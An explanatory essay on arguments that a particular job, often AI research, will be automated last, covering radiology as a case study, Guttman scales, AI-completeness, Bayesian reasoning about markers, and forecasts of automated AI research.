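# Last-job-to-fall arguments and the order in which AI capabilities arrive

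## What it means to say a job will be automated last

In a last-job-to-fall argument, a forecaster predicts that AI will automate a certain job or ability after all the others, and concludes that its automation will show that general automation has arrived or is about to. The job or ability placed last is the marker. People have used both chess and mathematics as markers. A common choice today is AI research itself, the work of designing, training and testing AI systems.

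A short post on the online forum LessWrong, *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, begins with the usual reasoning about AI research, which its author once found obvious. The reasoning is that AI can automate other jobs, so once AI development is automated, the automated developer would automate any jobs that remained, and none could outlast AI development for long.

The author later dropped this view. Current methods need a great deal of data, and collecting the data for a job other than AI development might take a long time, even for an AI. The AI might also need help from the people who do that job, who may fear for their skills and stall for as long as they can. AI developers accept the risk to their own skills and automate whatever they can. They put the most effort into AI development because they know that field best. On this account, AI development is automated first and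 other jobs follow.

### Two claims in one argument

A guess about the last job is not yet an argument. Bahat (2016), in *Silicon Valley's New Parlor Game?*, described a guessing game that came up almost daily in conversations with people in the technology industry: once machines do all the work, what will be "the last job" left for humans? Bahat, who runs the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, listed a judge, a therapist and a nurse among the candidates, and also an "AI trainer" who supplies machines with the data they need to outdo us. Players of this game only put jobs in order. A last-job-to-fall argument has two steps:

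1. **Order.** The marker will fall after every other job.
2. **Signal.** So when machines can do the marker, everything else has already fallen or soon will.

Let *t*(M) be the date on which machines become able to do the marker job, M, and *t*(J) the date for any other job J. The claim about order is that *t*(J) ≤ *t*(M) for every J. It follows directly that machines can do every other job by *t*(M). The words "or soon will" require only that *t*(J) ≤ *t*(M) + *d*, where *d* is some short delay. A marker can meet this looser condition without being last, and could even be first if all the other jobs follow within *d*.

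A person can therefore reject the claim that AI research will be automated last and still believe that its automation would signal that other jobs will soon follow. The LessWrong author expected AI development to be automated first, but allowed for a long delay before other jobs were. Many others also put it early but expect the delay to be short. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) calls it a "natural inference" that AI surpassing humans in every domain will arrive shortly after AI research is automated, and describes this as almost the default story of AI progress. Reed disputes that story. People who accept it don't have to believe that AI researchers will be the last people with jobs.

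The claim about order can also be true but uninformative. Suppose a small craft is automated last only because nobody thought it was worth paying for a machine to do it. By then, everyone will have seen the other jobs automated, so they will learn nothing new from this one. A job is a useful marker if its automation is easier to observe than the automation of "everything else", or if people can foresee when it will happen.

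People also run the argument in reverse, reasoning that general automation must be far off because machines cannot yet do the marker job. Any job that machines cannot do shows, without any theory of which job comes last, that they cannot yet do every job. But this doesn't show that general automation is far off, since machines might become able to do the marker job next month.

People who argue that a particular job will be automated last give different reasons. Some say it is the hardest task, some say it requires general intelligence, and others say automating it will lead to the automation of the rest. Their reason affects how long a delay they can allow between the automation of that job and the automation of the others.

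The order in which jobs are automated matters for forecasting because it determines what is still to come once AI research is automated. If AI research is the last job to be automated, little is left to predict. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, instead expects its automation to be a "Rubicon" beyond which the future is nearly impossible to forecast. Order also matters for safety policy because AI companies require stronger safeguards once a model has particular abilities, increasingly the ability to do AI research. If dangerous abilities arrive before the one that triggers a safeguard, the safeguard comes too late.

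### One occupation, several answers

Both claims assume that a job is automated on a particular date, but that date depends on what "automated" means. Radiology, the reading of X-rays and other medical images, shows how far apart the possible dates can be. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Knowable Magazine, he expected computers to replace them within five years. Ten years later, whether machines have automated radiology still depends on the definition used.

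**Task and occupation.** A task is a piece of work whose result one can describe and check, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. An occupation is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person to handle. AI has been able to do the pneumonia task for years. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article in Works in Progress, reports that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. But the article also explains that most radiology models looked for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest share of a day's work.

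Single models have since come to cover more tasks. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from about 450,000 patients. It takes in a complete MRI or CT examination, which can run to hundreds of image slices, and writes the full report. A further-trained version compares the scan with an earlier one to see whether a disease has progressed. The researchers compared Neuro-VL mainly with other AI models, using radiologists' reports as the reference, so the results do not show whether it reads scans as well as a radiologist. They do show that one model can now handle reading a brain scan as a single task, where separate models used to answer a long list of separate questions.

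Even so, reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and to patients, and teaching. A reader objected in the comments that this figure understates the share, because the total includes meals and personal time, along with teaching and hands-on procedures that not every radiologist does. The reader expected a typical image-reading radiologist to spend most of the working day on images. The objection seems fair, and it makes the distinction between the task and the occupation more important, because how much of an occupation a machine has taken over depends on whose version of the occupation one has in mind.

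Splitting a job into tasks also replaces one forecast with several. A researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, did this for their own job. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model at the first try by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data. If an occupation is automated only when its last necessary task is, then its place in a ranking of occupations depends on whichever necessary task takes longest to automate.

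**Feasibility and adoption.** Feasibility means that a machine could do the work, while adoption means that people use machines for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers and told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

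Radiology has many AI tools, but their use lags behind. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. One 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists who used AI at all in their practice at 48%, and most of the tools assist a doctor who still reads the scan and signs the report. Works in Progress attributes much of the lag to rules and contracts. A tool that works without a doctor must meet a much higher regulatory standard, including proof that it will reject images it cannot handle. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one sells a policy with a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, so someone who looked only at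 employment would miss the automation that has taken place.

People can also adopt a machine before it does the work well. According to the same article, American clinics took up an early kind of computer-aided detection for mammograms, partly because the public insurer Medicare paid seven dollars extra per scan. By 2010, about 74% of the country's mammograms went through such software. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. How widely a machine is used therefore does not prove how well it does the work.

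Whether AI has matched humans at a task depends on which humans it is compared with. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult cases, each with one clear diagnosis, to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose AI models. In the late-summer results, the radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. In November, the same team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's newest model had reached 51%, which was above the trainees' average but still far below that of the certified radiologists.

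Survey writers face the same choice. One early survey asked about machines that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) deliberately chose a stricter standard, machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", but it still doesn't specify which workers the machines must outperform.

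An AI system that can do a task once may not be able to do it reliably and cheaply. A right answer in a test is worth less if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version of the RadLE benchmark, which was built around this problem. Each model must state its confidence and may answer "I don't know" without penalty. A confident correct answer earns full points, and a confident wrong one loses as many. Across 200 cases, the most accurate model was right nearly as often as the human experts. When the scoring took confidence into account, the experts scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of the 16 models scored 758.

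Reliability also means getting the same result when circumstances change. Some radiology tools perform as much as 20 percentage points worse on data from a hospital other than the one that supplied their training images. The wording of a request can matter as much. Zhao and colleagues showed models 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. When the question was neutral, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 88% of the time. When the question assumed an abnormality in a particular place, the figure fell to 51%. Neuro-VL, whose training included examples of correcting false premises, stayed above 95% throughout.

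Errors of this kind add to the cost of using a machine. CheXNet is free and can classify an X-ray in under a second on a single consumer graphics card, which is cheaper than any doctor. But if a doctor has to check each result, the cost must include the doctor's time. Checking also takes much of the original skill. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. So a machine may be able to do a task long before it can do it "more cheaply" in the surveys' sense.

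### Jobs in which being human is the advantage

People want a human to do some kinds of work, however good machines become. Bahat expected only this work, making things that customers buy because a person made them, to stay with humans forever. Examples include handmade goods, handwritten letters and human therapy. People might also prefer jury verdicts from other people, even if they knew that machines were less biased.

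Grace and colleagues also used the jury as an example in their 2024 paper. They told survey respondents to ignore aspects of a task or occupation in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine could weigh evidence better than any juror and still not be one, because the point of a jury is that other people judge the accused. If such roles counted, "every task" might never be reached, and the forecast date would depend on what people want from one another rather than on what machines can do. For the same reason, replacing jurors would be useless as a marker of AI capability.

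The instruction covers aspects of jobs, so most occupations stay in the survey with a part removed. It can be hard to decide what belongs to that part. Some patients may want to hear a diagnosis from a person simply because it is a person, and the instruction excludes that preference. It does not exclude an insurer's demand for a physician's signature, at least when the demand comes from a fear of costly mistakes, which better evidence about the software could remove. Several favourites in Bahat's guessing game, including the judge and the therapist, owe some of their staying power to a preference for a human as such. With such preferences set aside, a job can be last only because machines cannot yet do it, or cannot do it well and cheaply enough.

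## Three forms of the argument and what each assumes

The argument for placing a job last usually takes one of three forms. In the ladder form, the job comes last because it is the hardest task. In the completeness form, it comes last because it requires general intelligence, the ability to handle the whole range of problems that people handle. In the causal form, it comes last because automating it causes the rest to be automated. Many people hold more than one of these views, but the views rest on different premises, so evidence that refutes one may not affect another.

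### The ladder form

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape. Moravec put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The physicist Max Tegmark drew this landscape for the book *Life 3.0*. The caption, which *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, explains that height stands for how difficult a task is for computers, and that the rising sea stands for what computers can do. By the time the water covers a peak, it has covered everything lower. Anyone who picks out the highest peak and waits for it to go under is reasoning as follows:

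1. All tasks stand in one order of difficulty, and a machine that can do a task can do every task below it.
2. The marker stands at the top of this order.
3. A machine can do the marker.
4. *Conclusion:* That machine can do every task.

Statisticians call the pattern in the first premise a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who described it in 1944. A set of test items forms a Guttman scale if everyone who passes an item also passes every easier one, so you can tell which items someone passed from how many they passed. Perfect scales are rare, but researchers have found approximate ones for specific skills, narrow areas of knowledge and the ownership of household appliances.

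The table below gives an invented example, with the items in order of difficulty for people.

| | Count the apples on a table | Add two two-digit numbers | Multiply two three-digit numbers | Find the square root of a six-digit number within a minute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of four | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Child of eight | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Pupil of twelve | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
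| Mental arithmetic champion | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Pocket calculator | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

The four people fit the scale, but the calculator does not, because it can find the square root without being able to see the apples. It gets the same score as the twelve-year-old by passing different tasks, so the score is no longer enough to work out who can do what.

Guttman measured how well data fit a scale by taking one minus the share of entries that are errors. Here the scores mispredict two of the twenty entries, both in the calculator's row, which gives 0.90. The fit looks good only because four of the five rows describe people, and a scale that works well for people can still be wrong about a machine.

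A Guttman scale is always a hypothesis about a particular population, and Moravec gave a reason to doubt that a scale that holds for people would also hold for computers. In a passage quoted in *Life 3.0*, Diana's (2018) blog post about Tegmark's book, he describes computers as universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all tasks, while human abilities are strong "in areas long important for survival" and weak in things far removed from it. People count apples effortlessly because their ancestors had to see well, which tells us little about how hard it is to build a machine that sees. So an argument that begins "this is the hardest thing people do" also needs the premise that the order of difficulty is the same for machines.

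Moravec's landscape partly avoids this problem because its heights represent difficulty for computers. But a forecaster has to estimate those heights without relying on what people find hard. The landscape also has only one sea level, so all machines must gain capabilities in the same order. Suppose a camera app can count apples but cannot multiply. The app and the calculator can each do something the other cannot, so no single sea level describes both.

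Someone defending the ladder form could ask when at least one machine can do each task, rather than what any single machine can do. The calculator and the app together cover the whole table. The marker might still come last in this sense, even though single machines break the scale. The conclusion is then weaker, because "machines can do every task" may mean a thousand separate machines, each of which somebody had to build. The argument also loses the scale, which was its reason for expecting the marker to come last.

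A more promising fallback is to make the scale probabilistic, as most modern test theory does. A machine is then less likely to pass harder items, and one that can do the marker task can probably do most of the easier ones. We would need to measure the abilities of AI models to find out whether they line up even this loosely.

### The completeness form

In *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar of King's Business School in London say they expect AI to replace every job eventually, and they reject the usual candidates for the last one. They argue that lawyers are not safe, because GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and that nothing in the theory of computation prevents AI from doing the work of builders or surgeons. Patients who want a human touch could get it free from friends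 and family, guided by an app. They also consider the analysts who improve computers, the candidates closest to AI researchers, but argue that if AI ever reaches the theoretical limits of computation, human minds probably won't be able to help either.

The job they put last is "human feedback provider", someone who helps AI understand exactly what people want and when they want it. In their example, an AI that tries to work out how much salt to put in each mouthful of a person's food has to run experiments on that person. This job outlasts the others because once a computer understands people completely, "it can do any task that humans can do". With "general intelligence" in place of complete understanding, the argument has this structure:

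1. No machine can do the marker unless it has general intelligence.
2. A machine with general intelligence can do every other job, or can soon learn to.
3. A machine can do the marker.
4. *Conclusion:* Machines can do every other job, or soon will.

The second premise is doubtful for physical work. A machine that understood a plumber completely could predict what the plumber would do on any job, but it would still need something like hands to do the work. Tuncdogan and Acar expect robots to supply them. The first premise is doubtful too. An employer can stop paying for feedback once a model predicts people's answers well enough to be useful, and that may happen long before any machine understands people completely.

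The job could also outlast all others for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Each person is the authority on what they want, so the qualification for the job is being human, and the job would be as useless a marker of AI capability as jury service.

AI researchers have had a word for markers of this kind since the 1980s. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete". NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for solving that problem would give a fast method for solving them all. In a 1987 dissertation, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and likewise claimed that whoever solved one such problem could solve the others.

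Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, applied the term to natural language processing, arguing that a full solution would require a full solution to AI. In the same footnote, Mallery predicted a series of ever better partial systems. People would have to rewrite texts into a form the current system could handle, but would have less to rewrite as the systems improved. So even an early user of the term expected machines without general intelligence to do much useful language work.

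The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, gives vision and natural language as examples. It says these problems "may appear to be modular", but all attempts to solve them had failed because they seemed to need so much context and intelligence. The 1991 version dates this remark to 1991, and a later version repeats it with the date changed to 2003. A record of failure is good evidence that a problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that only general intelligence could solve it. LessWrong's *AI-complete* observes that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is, which turns the completeness form of the argument back into the ladder form.

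Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, a 2012 conference paper, tried to make the idea exact. The definition starts from a "human oracle", an imaginary function that takes in a string of text and returns an answer that any human mind could give. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. A problem C is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- C is itself an AI problem.
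- A polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C. (The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in writing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. The judge can pose any AI problem as a question, and the expected reply is the solution to that problem. A machine that could pass every possible Turing test could therefore solve every AI problem.

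Chess fails the second condition because a starting position can encode only a limited amount of information. Nobody can turn a question about contract law into a chess position. The formal definition has the advantage of giving a reason to reject a marker before any machine has mastered it, although Yampolskiy applied it to chess only after machines had beaten the champions.

The proof has three limits as a basis for forecasting. First, the oracle only exchanges text, so the definition does not cover physical work such as laying bricks. Second, the result depends on which humans the machine has to match. Yampolskiy distinguishes an oracle that combines the abilities of all human minds from one that gives their average answer, and a machine that matched only the average would not have a surgeon's knowledge. Third, the proof concerns a machine that solves every instance. A machine that replies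 convincingly in 95% of conversations may still fail every question about contract law, and any practical test contains only a sample of the possible questions.

### When a narrow method passes the test

The completeness form holds that no machine without general intelligence can do the marker task, so a single special-purpose machine that does it refutes the claim. Such a machine typically exploits a feature of the task that the people who chose the marker overlooked. For example, the rules may be fixed, which lets a computer search millions of possibilities, or most of the answers may already exist in an archive.

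By Yampolskiy's reasoning, question answering, for example, is AI-complete, but only if a question can refer back to earlier ones. If every question stands alone, a system such as IBM's Watson, which competed against human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can do well without being able to hold a conversation.

Someone who had chosen question answering as a marker could reply, fairly in this case, that the quiz was a bad test of it. Even before Watson existed, people ordinarily expected someone who answers questions to handle a follow-up such as "why was that?" The missing ability is also specific enough to test, so a defender can write down the better test, check that competent people pass it, and agree in advance to count any machine that passes.

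The reply stops being fair when the standard changes after every success. Suppose a machine learns to handle follow-up questions, and the defender next asks for humour, then originality. "General intelligence" then means whatever the newest machine lacks, so the first premise is true by definition and no result could count against it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a wider habit, in which people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it.

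In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed a formal definition that has the same effect by design. It counts an AI problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is difficult to find. Yampolskiy remarks that this decides which problems are hard by a vote among researchers. The definition makes sense in computer security, where a website needs a puzzle that today's programs cannot solve. It would be useless for choosing a marker, because a problem stops counting as hard as soon as a program solves it.

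Even if the reply is fair, forecasters who were watching the old test have had a false alarm. Someone whose first test had a loophole should also think it more likely that the next one does.

### The causal form

The reasoning that opens *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, and that its author later gave up, is an example of the causal form. With its unstated steps filled in, it reads:

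1. Once machines can do the marker, people will put them to work on it at scale.
2. That work will produce machines that can do all the remaining jobs.
3. It will do so within a short time, *d*.
4. Machines can do the marker.
5. *Conclusion:* Machines will be able to do every job within about *d*.

The second premise sounds plausible for AI research but for almost no other job, since few others consist of building machines that do jobs. The author's doubts about data and uncooperative workers apply to the third premise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made a forecast relevant to the fourth. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. One could accept that figure and still doubt that such systems would soon master nursing.

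The first premise concerns adoption, because an automated AI researcher can't automate anything unless someone runs it. The other two forms can ignore adoption. In the ladder form, for example, the conclusion follows as soon as a machine can do the hardest task, even if the machine is never used outside the laboratory.

The causal form does not assume that the marker is difficult or requires general intelligence. If a system were excellent at designing and training AI models but useless at everything else, it would refute the claim that AI research requires general intelligence. The causal form would still hold, because the system could still build the machines that take over the remaining jobs.

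Yampolskiy makes a shorter version of the same argument about programming. He defines programming as turning a plain-language description into a program that meets all stated and unstated requirements. An oracle that could always do this could also pass the Turing test, because one could ask it for a program that replies as an average human would. Programming is therefore "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. It is not AI-complete, because it includes tasks that humans are not known to be able to do, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test. The oracle delivers its program immediately, but a real developer has to collect data, run experiments and wait for results. Most of the dispute over the causal form is about how long that takes.

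Tegmark combined the causal form with the ladder form. In a passage that *AI: The Great Flood* quotes, he compares machine ability to a rising sea, which reaches a critical level when machines can design AI. Until then, humans improve the machines. Afterwards machines can improve machines, perhaps much faster, "rapidly submerging all land". AI design doesn't need to be the highest peak, because the ladder form covers the tasks below it, which machines can already do by then, and the causal form covers the tasks above it.

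How soon the rest follows depends on what the new machines need in order to learn. Overcoming Bias' review *Tegmark's Book of Foom* points out that the AI in Tegmark's fictional scenario has neither vast amounts of hardware nor large datasets of past performance, yet within three days it can read and write like a human and make world-class animated films. The discussion of *AI development as the first fully-automated job* includes a much slower possibility, in which competence increases only gradually and there is no intelligence explosion. Both scenarios are versions of the causal form, with very different values of *d*.

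### What "last" leaves open

The claim about order, *t*(J) ≤ *t*(M) for every other job J, gives a latest date for the other jobs but no earliest date. Suppose machines master the marker in 2050. They might have mastered all the other jobs in 2030, one at a time between 2030 and 2050, or all in 2049, and the claim would hold in each case. Someone who waits for the marker as a warning could therefore be twenty years late. If machines haven't mastered the marker by 2045, we also can't tell from that how much they can already do.

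Forecasters do not know these dates, so they can only believe that the marker will *probably* be last. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Before anyone knows the marker's date, *p* is also the probability that machines will be able to do everything else when the marker arrives. It can be much lower than a forecaster's confidence about any single job. Suppose there are 50 other jobs, and for each one the forecaster is 99% sure that the marker will come no earlier. The 1% chances of error could add up to 50%, so *p* could be as low as 0.50. If the errors are independent, *p* is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

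When the marker arrives can change this probability. If the arrival dates are independent, a marker that arrives surprisingly early has probably arrived before some of the other tasks. If one common factor drives all the dates, as the ladder form suggests, an early marker is a sign that the other tasks are early too.

### How much the marker's arrival should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem shows how much a marker's arrival should move a forecast. Let G be the hypothesis that general automation is near, and E the observation that a machine can do the marker. Suppose a forecaster begins with a probability of 0.10 for G. If G is true, the marker is 95% likely to have appeared. If G is false, it is only 5% likely to have appeared. Then:

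P(G | E) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68.

The marker's arrival raises the probability from 10% to 68%. Now suppose that a narrow method can do the marker, which makes it 50% likely to appear even if general automation is not near:

P(G | E) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.545 ≈ 0.17.

The same event now raises the probability only to 17%. In both calculations, the marker would almost certainly have appeared if general automation was near. They differ only in the chance of a false alarm. With these numbers, that chance has to be below about 10.6% for the marker's arrival to make it more likely than not that general automation is near.

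A forecaster may not know whether a narrow method exists. If the two cases seem equally likely beforehand, the chance of a false alarm is 27.5%, and the marker's arrival raises the probability to about 28%. Learning how the machine did the task could then raise the forecast to 68% or lower it to 17%, so the method deserves as much attention as the result.

The calculation also applies to the argument that general automation must be far off because the marker has not appeared. With the first set of numbers, the marker's absence lowers the probability of G from 10% to about 0.6%. This result depends heavily on assuming that, if general automation is near, the marker is 95% likely to have appeared already. A marker that really comes last may appear only at the very end. If that likelihood is just 50%, the marker's absence lowers the probability of G only to about 5.5%.

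The ladder and completeness forms both give reasons to think that false alarms are rare, but a narrow method for AI research undermines both. The causal form gives a different reason, which is that in most worlds where machines can do AI research, general automation would soon follow. This reason still holds if the method is narrow, but a shortage of data for the other jobs weakens it.

### What would count against each form

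The ladder form is the easiest to test early, because nobody has to wait for a machine that can do the marker. The strict version is false if two machines can each do something the other cannot. The probabilistic version allows some reversals, but it is wrong if success on hard tasks barely predicts success on easier ones. The most direct evidence against either version would be a machine that does the marker reliably but repeatedly fails at tasks the forecaster had ranked well below it.

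The completeness form would be false if a machine met a preset standard for the marker but could not do ordinary work elsewhere, even after a reasonable chance to learn it. Rapid progress on the marker from techniques that improve nothing else would be earlier evidence against this form. Failure at physical work would count only if the original claim covered physical work.

The causal form is compatible with machines mastering AI research first, but a long period in which they do AI research at scale and still cannot do many other jobs would be evidence against it. Partial automation could give a hint sooner, if machines took over a growing share of AI research and their pace in mastering other jobs did not change. Slow adoption in those jobs would not count, because the conclusion is about what machines can do. A forecaster also has to say how large *d* is, since otherwise no delay could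 refute the claim.

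## Whether automating AI research would automate everything else

The causal form of the argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, which Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century.

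Good's machine can already do all intellectual work before the explosion begins. It can design machines only because it can do everything else that minds do. Forecasters today usually start with less, a system that is good at AI research and perhaps mediocre at other work. They therefore have to explain something that Good could leave out, which is how such a system leads to machines that can do the other jobs. Their chain of reasoning has four links, each with its own assumption:

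1. **AI models do AI research.** This assumes that models can learn all of the work, including deciding which questions deserve an experiment.
2. **Research speeds up.** This assumes that a shortage of researchers is what holds progress back, rather than a shortage of chips to run experiments on.
3. **Faster research leads to much better models.** This assumes that automated researchers get better at finding ideas faster than good ideas become harder to find.
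4. **The better models learn the remaining jobs.** This assumes that they can get the data and equipment those jobs require, and that progress in AI research also makes models better at learning nursing or sales.

A forecaster who gives each link an 80% chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about 41%.

### Why AI research might come early

A computer can check many of the results of AI research, such as whether a program runs or whether a change makes a model train faster. These checks can provide the scores for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models many skills. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an automatic score determines which attempts to reinforce. Clark gives the example of kernels, the low-level code that tells a chip how to carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. Models can practise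 writing kernels without a person to mark their work.

The data is also available. Reed observes that most writing about a task only describes it or gives advice, whereas code is the programmer's actual work, and the internet has a great deal of it. AI companies can produce much of what the internet lacks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that these companies have unrestricted access to where AI research happens. If a model does some part of the research badly, its developers can study what goes wrong, then write demonstrations and build exercises to correct it.

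*AI development as the first fully-automated job* noted that developers also want to automate their own work. Investors now fund them to do it. Clark reports that one startup, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million to automate AI research, and that OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026.

These advantages matter most if AI research is mainly programming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists this as one of the beliefs needed to expect substantial automation soon. On this view, AI researchers mostly optimise software, design and test experiments, and build interfaces, and much of that work is software engineering.

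Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for the opposite order, in which AI takes over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, the essay judges that only six require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The remaining tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease. The essay argues that by the time machines can do all of this, they will probably have taken over many routine jobs.

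AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, so medical scientists are a poor guide to their work, but the argument also applies outside the laboratory. Like people in many office jobs, AI researchers have to use ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues and keep a complex project on course for months. If models learn these general skills last, they may become able to do AI research and much office work at about the same time.

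### Clark's forecast

Clark's estimate of at least 60% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 comes with a lower one, 30%, for 2027. Clark made both in May 2026, on the basis of many tests that each cover a part of the work. Four of them show how fast the scores rose:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in published software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (spring 2026) |
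| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make a small language model train faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

On the last task, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Clark also cites the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Clark says these horizons grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

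The AI agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they had to train small language models further to raise the models' scores on other tests. The models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by AI companies' researchers scored 51%.

Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure about research. The argument for expecting full automation anyway is that the field rarely needs new ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers mostly take a working system, make it larger and fix what breaks. A fairly uncreative AI could therefore still improve its successors, though more slowly than a creative one.

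Clark thinks some creativity is necessary, so the figure for 2027 is only 30%. In a reply to an Import AI reader, Clark said the evidence on "big paradigm-shifting insights" was thin. If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2028, Clark will take this as a sign that current methods have a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent a fix.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a later test of this kind of inventiveness. AI agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The percentage could be very different for another technique, but the result fits Clark's distinction between engineering, where the evidence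 for automation was strong, and invention, where it was still weak in autumn 2026.

AI research can speed up before models can do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR had found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

### Experiments need computing power

An automated researcher can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but somebody still has to find the chips to run them. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this can matter. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

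1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does half of the work of research a hundred times faster, and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, research goes about nine times as fast. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this relationship, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that the remaining bottlenecks could largely cancel the benefit of fast AI agents.

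Amdahl's law treats the division of work as fixed, but researchers with plenty of labour and few chips would change how they work. They could, for example, run smaller experiments or think longer about which ones to run. How far this helps depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of another.

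Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the figure for AI research were similar, a feedback loop running on software improvements alone would die out before making AI ten times more efficient, but nobody has a good estimate for AI research. The essay notes that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter but does not show how much. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to improve the evidence.

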